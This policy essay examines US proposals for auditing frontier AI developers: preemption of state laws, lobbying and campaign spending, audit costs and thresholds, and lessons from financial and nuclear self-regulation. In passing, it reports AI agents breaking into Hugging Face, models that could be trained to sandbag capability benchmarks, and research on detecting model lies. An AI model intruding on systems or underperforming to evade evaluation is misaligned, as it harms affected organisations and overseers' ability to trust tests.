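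Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025, when it considered a ten-year moratorium that offered no federal rules in exchange. Amodei publicly fought it. The Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November 2025, a group affiliated with Leading the Future announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal standard. In December, President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

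In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have hired licensed auditors every six months and given them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the organisations that objected to its preemption of state laws.

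The threshold for needing a licensed auditor then rose, while the threshold for needing any audit fell. The June draft required licensed auditors for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. July's FRONTIER Act reserves licensed verifiers for the very largest developers but extends a lighter, unlicensed audit to much smaller ones. A developer earning $1 billion a year would have needed a licensed auditor under the draft but could use an unlicensed one under the bill. Halden, at $300 million a year, went from exempt to covered. Bills don't record who asked for a change, so the new thresholds are poor evidence against any particular company.

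The July bill's preemption clause was a ceiling, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns it into a floor.

In his November essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei also asks for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed, while OpenAI's June blueprint would have federal law override the state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on liability, since neither wants a federal law to give developers a blanket exemption from it.

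The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, argues for a single set of national AI rules. Its chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year, but he signed it.

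Meta may disagree with Amodei about liability. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of big technology companies, accuses Meta of trying to insert total immunity from child-safety and privacy claims into the Kids Online Safety Act (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Legal claims of that kind are unrelated to catastrophic risk, but if the accusation is accurate, Meta was seeking the kind of protection that Amodei thinks an AI safety law should never give.

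A company could sensibly accept a federal audit in exchange for preemption, because it would gain whenever the federal audit was easier to pass than the state audits it prevented. The preemption clause therefore matters as much as the audit clause for the corrosive form of capture.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend little on lobbying by industry standards. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the 2025 federal totals for both, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives those for Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Raw Story reports a higher figure for Alphabet. The spring 2026 figures come from Issue One.

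| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI are rapidly increasing their lobbying spending. From July to September, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Including the first-quarter figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), their nine-month totals are about $5.7 million for Anthropic and $3.7 million for OpenAI. Each had already passed its total for 2025.

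The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes, not whether the company was for or against them. OpenAI's list for the third quarter includes safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies may need that protection to agree on safety standards, but it would also help companies that wanted to form a cartel.

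PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI companies also want to shape the rules on whether developers publish their models' parameters, known as open weights. This issue is the most relevant to critics who expect a cartel, because a restriction on open weights would remove the closed companies' cheapest competitors. The article doesn't specify which company wants which rule.

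### Campaign money on both sides

The super PACs have far more money than the lobbyists. Leading the Future has raised $125 million and its rival, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and another $100 million is tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First in February, after Meta had announced $65 million for two committees of its own, aimed at state elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors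 to industry groups before the midterm elections.

Most of the money is on the side of no regulation, but Public First supports candidates who want more government oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to an Intercept analysis of official records cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It may also discourage legislators from sponsoring audit laws.

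Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it reported $34 million in cash. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) links the AI committees' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

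The committee also backed Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He later co-wrote the federal audit bill, but the committee endorsed him before he published the June draft, so the endorsement does not show support for audits. The committee's choices are more consistent with wanting a single federal law than with opposing every rule.

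### What the record supports

Anthropic sought weaker enforcement in 2024 and got some of it. Since then it has funded candidates who favour stricter oversight, and Amodei has opposed broad preemption. A company that wanted a rubber stamp would be unlikely to do this. The best evidence that Anthropic seeks barriers to competition is Amodei's support for three bills, unrelated to audits, that would restrict exports of AI chips. The latest version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. This would hurt Chinese rivals far more than an audit fee would hurt an American start-up. The ban also has a national-security rationale, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

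OpenAI's conduct fits the charge of seeking weak rules better than the charge of seeking barriers to entry. It opposed SB 1047 and wants state laws displaced, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman asked for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in an interview this autumn. Its support for compulsory federal audits and its acceptance of liability count against the charge of seeking weak rules. The evidence that it seeks barriers is thin and consists mainly of its interest in antitrust protection.

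Andreessen Horowitz has opposed state regulation through letters, and its founders have done so through donations. The firm can fairly say it is defending the start-ups it funds, but its interests aren't only those of small companies. Meta funded state candidates friendly to the industry, which suggests that it also wants weaker rules. The record doesn't support accusing Google of seeking either regulatory capture or weaker rules, mainly because spending totals don't show what its lobbyists asked for.

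None of this amounts to capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require proof that an industry's efforts moved policy away from the public interest. SB 1047 comes closest, because the bill was softened after a lobbying letter. But it never became law, and the softer version may not have been worse for the public, because in 2024 an auditor might not have known how to decide whether to certify a model. Elsewhere the industry has often lost, as it did in the Senate and in Connecticut.

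### Why conduct can't settle motive

In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to create a new agency or dictate the content of safety plans. Two years later it asked Congress for mandatory tests and a power to block releases. The change could make a reader suspicious, because Anthropic is now worth close to $1 trillion and can easily afford rules that would have been a burden when it was smaller.

But Anthropic had predicted the change in its August 2024 letter, writing that prescriptive rules might make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew which practices worked. A company that believed this would have acted as Anthropic did, but so would one that was waiting until it could bear the cost more easily than its rivals. Managers may also believe the safety argument and enjoy the commercial advantage, and readers couldn't tell from their letters which of these was true.

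An executive's motives are also hard to separate from the company's. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on the company's behalf, and he and his wife donated to Leading the Future. The donation is evidence about his motives, but it doesn't prove OpenAI's policy.

Choices that disadvantage a company are more informative than its letters. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September, when the bill would still have barred states from adding their own audit requirements. Trahan's version keeps the audits and allows stricter state laws. If OpenAI supports that version too, it will be harder to argue that it accepted audits only to avoid state regulation.

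## Which companies must be audited

Most of the audit proposals exempt small companies because the cost of an audit is largely fixed. The auditor has to learn how the developer trained its model, test the model, interview staff and write a report, and this work doesn't shrink in proportion to the developer's revenue.

An audit would cost $10 million a year under the earlier assumption, which is 20% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million, 2% for one with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion.

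### What an audit might cost

The $10 million is an assumption, as there seems to be no published price for a frontier AI audit. People still disagree about which risks matter most and how to measure them, as the Center for Democracy and Technology notes, so nobody can say how much work a full audit involves. As a rough check, AVERI sought $13 million to cover its 14 staff. If that was for one year, $10 million would pay about 11 people for a year.

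A narrow investigation can be much smaller. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation took three researchers six days, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Published estimates for other duties are mostly far below $10 million. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, state economists assumed that a risk assessment under California's privacy law would take 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, which comes to about $6,800 per company in the first year. For the EU's AI Act, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs.

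If a frontier audit cost $500,000, it would take 1% of revenue from the company earning $50 million, 0.1% from one earning $500 million and 0.001% from one earning $50 billion. The smallest company would still pay a thousand times the share of revenue that the largest would, but it could probably survive. Under the 17% estimate, the cost would grow with the project and so fall about equally on every company, but it would come to $17 million for a $100 million training run.

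Financial auditing suggests that the fixed part is large. A survey by the consultancy Protiviti, reported in GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), asked companies what they spent internally on complying with the US law on financial controls. Those with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion averaged between $1 million and $1.3 million, and those above $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. (GAO is the US Congress's own auditor, and it warns that the survey doesn't represent all companies.)

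AI audits also have a cost that financial audits don't, because testing a model takes computing power. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's depth of access to the model, number of questions and computing power. In some cases one resource could replace another, so a developer with little money might cut its bill by giving the auditor deeper access. But extra computing power did little to make up for limited access when the auditor was trying to detect a developer swapping in false answers. Two of the three simulations used small models built for the purpose, so the results can't be used to estimate prices.

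### What a threshold does

A threshold spares every company below it the cost of an audit, but it also gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. Suppose Halden has revenue of exactly $500 million, the most it can have without needing an audit in Illinois, and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If it grows past the threshold, a $10 million audit will cancel out the profit on its next $50 million of sales. Halden would therefore earn less profit with revenue of $530 million than with $500 million.

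A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow through that range in about seven weeks, and would be unlikely to slow down to avoid an audit. One growing by 5% a year would need about two years, and might well limit its growth to avoid one. If the audit cost only $500,000, the range would shrink to $2.5 million and few companies would care.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs and heavy penalties together encourage "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while escaping as much of it as possible. A company could avoid a revenue threshold by putting its AI business in a small subsidiary. California and Illinois prevent this by counting the revenue of affiliates. A threshold based on computing power is easier to avoid, because a developer can choose to use slightly less than the threshold amount.

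### Compute, revenue or capability

One advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, at around $100 million. An ordinary start-up can't afford that. In early 2025, fewer than ten developers seemed to have trained a model with even 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

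Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* estimates that California's SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Brookings also claims that the compute threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. This seems inconsistent with its own count, since the law applies only to developers of models above that threshold. It also looks wrong because a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations was already within a factor of seven of the threshold.

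A fixed compute threshold becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $100 million will cost $50 million, and smaller companies will cross the threshold. New York's legislature originally chose a threshold in dollars, covering developers that spend more than $100 million on compute, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. A dollar threshold exempts poorer developers for longer, but the same $100 million buys a more powerful model each year, so dangerous models might eventually fall outside the law.

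Compute thresholds also work poorly for companies that improve someone else's model. A developer could download a model that cost $100 million to train and spend $20 million making it better at writing code. *Defending Compute Thresholds* discusses a cut-off for such further training at 15% of the computing power used to train the original model, which probably only large organisations could afford to exceed. Brundage and colleagues would instead count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, whether by further training or by adding major features such as tool use.

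Revenue thresholds select companies that can pay for an audit, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that California's revenue threshold could cover a different group of companies from New York's original threshold. A lab that spends $150 million on compute and earns $100 million would have been exempt in California but not in New York.

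A capability threshold, which Hassabis prefers, comes closest to measuring the danger itself. But a model has to be tested to find out whether it meets the threshold, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the relevant benchmarks. Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label, which he calls a "prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral. Some probably would, at least while the tests are voluntary and failing them has no consequences.

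The table applies four of the rules to invented developers. Assume that all four have models with frontier-level scores.

| Developer | Illinois audit? | Review under Anthropic's framework? | FRONTIER Act audit? | Tests under Hassabis's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: over 10^26 operations, $50 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halden: 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million in revenue, $700 million in research spending | No | No | Yes | Yes |
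| New lab: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thrifty open-weight lab: 5 × 10^25 operations, $200 million in revenue, $300 million in research spending | No | No | No | Yes |

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer needs an audit only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue, so a new lab that sells nothing is exempt however much it spends. This is worrying because the agents that caused the trouble in the summer of 2026 were still being tested, and a lab without customers can run tests too. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by accepting high research spending in place of revenue.

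Every type of threshold would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers. TechCentral says DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are close to frontier-class capabilities, and points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make these companies submit their models. A compute or revenue rule would also make officials depend on a foreign company's own figures. With a capability rule, they could at least test a Chinese model once it was public.

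### The 75-million-dollar line in American accounting

The best evidence on how companies respond to an audit threshold comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its financial controls, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and record it. An outside auditor must then report on that assessment. From 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly let companies postpone these duties if the shares held by outsiders, known as the public float, were worth less than $75 million.

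Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used that line as a natural experiment. Companies with floats of $74 million and $76 million should be much alike, but only the larger had to comply, so a jump in costs at the line is probably due to the rule. In the abstract of his 2007 draft, reproduced by the fraud-investigation firm Sequence Inc. (2007), Iliev reports that average annual audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300. The extra $511,600 was about 0.7% of a $75 million float.

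The audits also led companies to report their earnings more cautiously. On balance, though, Iliev found that compliance lowered the market value of small firms. Shareholders pay for a financial audit and are also the main people it protects, so a lower share price suggests that they thought the audit wasn't worth its cost. Share prices wouldn't show whether an AI audit was worth its cost, because it mainly protects people who own no shares in the developer.

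Companies near a threshold can also choose which side to be on. *Bunching and the Public Firm* (2022) warns that this can bias comparisons like Iliev's. For example, if well-run companies were better at staying exempt, the companies above the threshold would look worse for reasons unrelated to the audit. Iliev's draft reports that his results held after he adjusted for this.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied whether companies stayed small to avoid compliance. They compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies were a useful control group because they had little to gain from shrinking below $75 million. Under the rules at the time, a company already above that threshold could become exempt only if its float and revenue both stayed under $25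 million for two years. To rule out differences that predated the law, the study also compared similar groups from 1999 to 2001. The full sample covered 6,946 company-years.

The April 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues gives these results:

- After the law, being exempt raised a company's chance of staying under $75 million the next year by 8.5 percentage points more than before.
- Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their assets, compared with smaller exempt companies.
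- The same group became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which keeps a company's value down.
- Exempt companies published more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, just before the date on which the SEC's rules measured their float.

The cut in investment matters most for AI. A few weeks of negative press releases do little lasting harm, but a company that invests less may never become a serious competitor. The evidence on bad news is also weaker, since it rests on only 175 observations. However, *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* separately found that companies near the threshold briefly depressed their market value, and that they were more likely to do so if the chief executive was powerful. Some managers may have been protecting themselves from scrutiny as well as saving their shareholders money.

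It is less clear that the law drove companies out of the stock market. Between 2002 and 2004, 370 companies withdrew their shares from registration with the SEC, compared with 114 in the four years from 1998. But *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research by Coates and Srinivasan, found that most companies that went private after the law were too small to have ever been subject to section 404. The number of small companies joining the market had started to fall before the law, and it didn't recover after Congress exempted them.

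### How the exemptions grew

The Sarbanes-Oxley threshold rose over time, whereas critics of AI audits worry that a threshold will start high and come down later. Congress made the exemption below $75 million permanent in 2010. Two years later it allowed newly listed companies with revenue under about $1 billion to go up to five years without the auditor's report. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million if their revenue was below $100 million, which helped biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before they can sell it.

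In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's report only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The requirement would still cover 19.2% of companies, which account for 93.5% of the market's public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. A threshold can therefore exempt most companies and still protect most investors' money. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI threshold, because a single exempt model could do a great deal of damage.

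Compliance also seems to have become cheaper. GAO found that among companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. In an older study that GAO reviewed, the increase between 2004 and 2007 was more than 50%. The comparison is rough because GAO's sample had only 98 companies, but regulators did remove some unnecessary audit procedures in 2007. Early AI audits may likewise cost more than later ones.

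It is hard to tell how much harm the exemptions did. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of ordinary exempt companies had to correct a serious error in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of the medium-sized companies that needed the auditor's report. For newly listed companies with the temporary exemption, the figure was 4%. Young companies may make more mistakes whether or not they are exempt, so the exemption may not be the cause. Still, the figures are a reason for caution about exempting an AI company merely because it is new.

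### Open-weight developers

Suppose Halden publishes the weights of Halden 5 in March, and an auditor discovers in November that the model can break into well-defended company networks. By then, as TechCentral points out, no authority can recall the model. A yearly audit therefore comes too late for an open-weight model, and a useful check has to happen before release.

Some open-weight developers may also be unable to pay for an audit. Meta could afford any plausible fee, but a non-profit lab that gives its model away may have no revenue. A revenue threshold would exempt that lab, even though nobody could withdraw its model if something went wrong. Without the exemption, the fee might force the lab to stop releasing models.

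The cost of audits is a smaller problem today than it may seem. Anyone who trains a model with 10^26 operations has raised about $100 million, and a $500,000 audit would add half a percent to that. Even a $10 million audit would add 10%, which is a heavy burden but perhaps not a prohibitive one. The developers who couldn't pay are those who train with much less computing power or who improve a model published by someone else. There will be more of them near the frontier as computing gets cheaper.

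Open weights also make part of the auditor's job easier. In one of their simulations, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by four language models, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese model Qwen. The weights of all four are public, so researchers can study the models' internals without the developers' permission. The lie detector worked much better with access to even one layer of the model's internal calculations. However, public weights don't show how a developer guards its unreleased models, and this kind of study usually begins after the model is released. Companies that host the model for customers could still use the findings as a warning.

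The most workable answer is probably a state-funded test before release, limited to open-weight models that score near the frontier. Developers would pay no fee, but the test would still delay their releases, and the requirement wouldn't bind developers abroad. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his company's latest model openly. The United States could stop American companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but people could still download it. If the rule held back only American open-weight developers, their users might switch to Chinese models, and the public would be no safer. The capture objection is strongest here, because closed American companies would face less competition at home while the danger remained.

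### The company about to cross the line

A company that builds a product on someone else's model, without substantially improving the model, wouldn't need an audit under any of the rules in the table, so the exemptions protect ordinary start-ups. They give much less protection to a well-funded newcomer that is about to become subject to audits.

A newcomer to frontier AI can probably afford the audit fee but may struggle to find an auditor. After Sarbanes-Oxley, small companies had to compete with large ones for a limited supply of auditors, according to Gao and colleagues, and fees rose sharply. There are far fewer AI auditors than financial auditors, and the leading developers can book them first. If a law bars companies from releasing a model without an audit, a newcomer could lose months waiting for an auditor while its larger rivals keep releasing models.

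Legislators could give newcomers more time, but it would be safer to help them pay for their first audits, and to reserve some auditors' time for them, than to leave their models unchecked. The SEC's 2026 proposal would guarantee every newly listed company five years before the full duties apply, according to *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). That is too long for AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago.

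Whether thresholds will fall later depends partly on who can change them. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits and let the attorney general redefine a "large developer", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later version would require a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, according to another legislative analysis. Lawmakers would have to vote on any change, making it harder for an official to lower the threshold quietly at an incumbent's request, but also harder to raise it quickly when cheaper computing brings small companies within reach of 10^26 operations. Congress addressed a similar problem for newly listed companies by having their revenue limit adjusted for inflation every five years, and an AI law could similarly tie its compute threshold to the cost of training.

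The burden can also grow while the threshold stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's demands, since the company hadn't grown nearly as much. Officials replied that the auditing standard hadn't changed since 2007.

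## Who writes the standards

Suppose an AI model breaks into a mock company network in three of forty attempts, or 7.5%. An honest auditor would have to fail the model under a standard that allows no successful break-ins, but pass it under one that allows them in up to 10% of attempts. Whoever writes the standard therefore decides much of the result before the audit begins.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for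 testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to turn their existing safety promises into testable standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026). That would be useful because many of the promises are vague. But a precaution that none of the three companies has promised might never become a standard.

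Stan reports that the original plan was for a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a public regulator, and only the private half of that model remains in the plan. Accountants and nuclear plant operators have also policed themselves, and the government took over much more of the work in accounting than in nuclear power.

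### Stockbrokers and FINRA

American stockbrokers began to discipline one another in the 1790s, and for well over a century the government mostly let them regulate themselves. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges continue governing themselves, but gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) authority over them. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it.

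Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how Congress expanded the SEC's power over the private regulators' rules and penalties in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in their work. In 1983 Congress also ended an arrangement that let brokers answer directly to the SEC, so almost all of them had to join a private association. FINRA said in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed in the Supreme Court, that Congress wanted to avoid the cost of hiring enough SEC staff to do the same job.

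FINRA dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged its regulatory work with the New York Stock Exchange's. It now supervises more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. FINRA drafts the rules, but the SEC must approve them and can delete rules or add its own. Member firms fund FINRA entirely through fees and fines. They also choose some of its board members, and the board appoints the rest, so the government chooses none.

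FINRA requires its public board members to outnumber those from the industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) warns that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. An AI board with a majority of outsiders would have the same weakness, especially if the board picked them itself.

Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms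 that work on securities cases, and one year is a short trial. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran enforcement at FINRA.

### What the Alpine case means for private regulators

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned a broker called Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying the order and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. A broker can do little business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion could have closed Alpine before any public official had reviewed the case.

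Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without enough government control. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *DC Circuit Review* calls it narrow. The court let FINRA's proceedings continue and left open whether the Constitution requires public officials to appoint the people who run those proceedings. One judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped FINRA from enforcing its rules at all.

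The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. That leaves FINRA's structure intact but allows later challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reports that FINRA has proposed rules to delay expulsions and some other penalties.

If Congress forbade the sale of frontier models without a certificate from a private standards body, that body's refusal to certify Halden would resemble what FINRA tried to do to Alpine. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a public official would probably have to review the refusal before it took effect. The review would take time, but it would protect Halden from a body that its larger rivals fund.

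Frazier thinks any FINRA for AI faces a dilemma. With little supervision, a private body that doesn't answer to the public could decide which companies may compete, but close supervision would bring the appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The companies' planned Standards Authority avoids the constitutional problem only because it has no legal power to keep anyone out of the market. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of it because private verifiers would report a danger, but the Secretary of Commerce would issue the order to suspend a model.

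### Accountants before and after Enron

Until 2002 the American accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, the rules for checking a company's accounts. From 1977 the large firms also reviewed one another's work, and none ever failed a review. The profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which supervised these reviews. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether the firms were independent of their clients, the profession refused to fund them.

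The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, should have challenged. Within weeks, Deloitte & Touche finished reviewing Andersen and gave it a clean report. A reviewer in this scheme had little reason to be harsh, since another large firm would soon review it.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also requires the section 404 audits described earlier. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and to inspect and punish accounting firms. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. The board is funded by compulsory fees, mainly on listed companies based on their market value. Accounting firms therefore can't cut its budget when it annoys them, as the profession did to an earlier board in 2000.

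In 2003 the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted the auditing profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and some were still in force twenty years later. An AI standards board would probably start with the AI companies' documents in the same way, and might take as long to replace them.

Its inspectors have been much harsher than the peer reviewers were. In 2023 they found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% at the four largest American firms. These rates exaggerate the problem, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. The peer reviewers judged a firm's procedures as a whole, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Still, given how many weak audits inspectors have found, it is hard to believe that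 no firm deserved to fail a peer review before 2002.

Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI company could similarly gain inside knowledge of its auditors' methods by recruiting from the small group of people who test its models.

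Inspections can also make a standard more demanding without any change to its text, because auditors do extra work to avoid criticism from inspectors. This may explain why the audit of the company in the previous section kept growing under the same standard. A legislator who wants to know what an AI standard will cost therefore has to look at how inspectors apply it.

The PCAOB's independence from accountants left it dependent on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The provision was dropped after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't qualify for the fast-track procedure that protects budget bills. The board therefore survived because of a procedural rule, which is weak protection. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. *PCAOB's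 Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) names Jim Logothetis as the board's chair in September 2026.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electricity companies founded within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, runs the nuclear industry's inspection scheme. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO reveals the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of the worst plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a bad one can cost a company money.

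Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each company had a selfish reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

INPO writes standards of good practice that go beyond the legal minimum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, writes the binding rules and can close a plant. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on that power. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years, but the threat of embarrassment had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a highly critical assessment, and the company's top executives left.

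The agency could also rely too heavily on the institute. In the 1980s Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant workers, and the NRC largely left the job to INPO's accreditation programme. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1990 that this didn't satisfy the law, so the NRC had to write binding rules.

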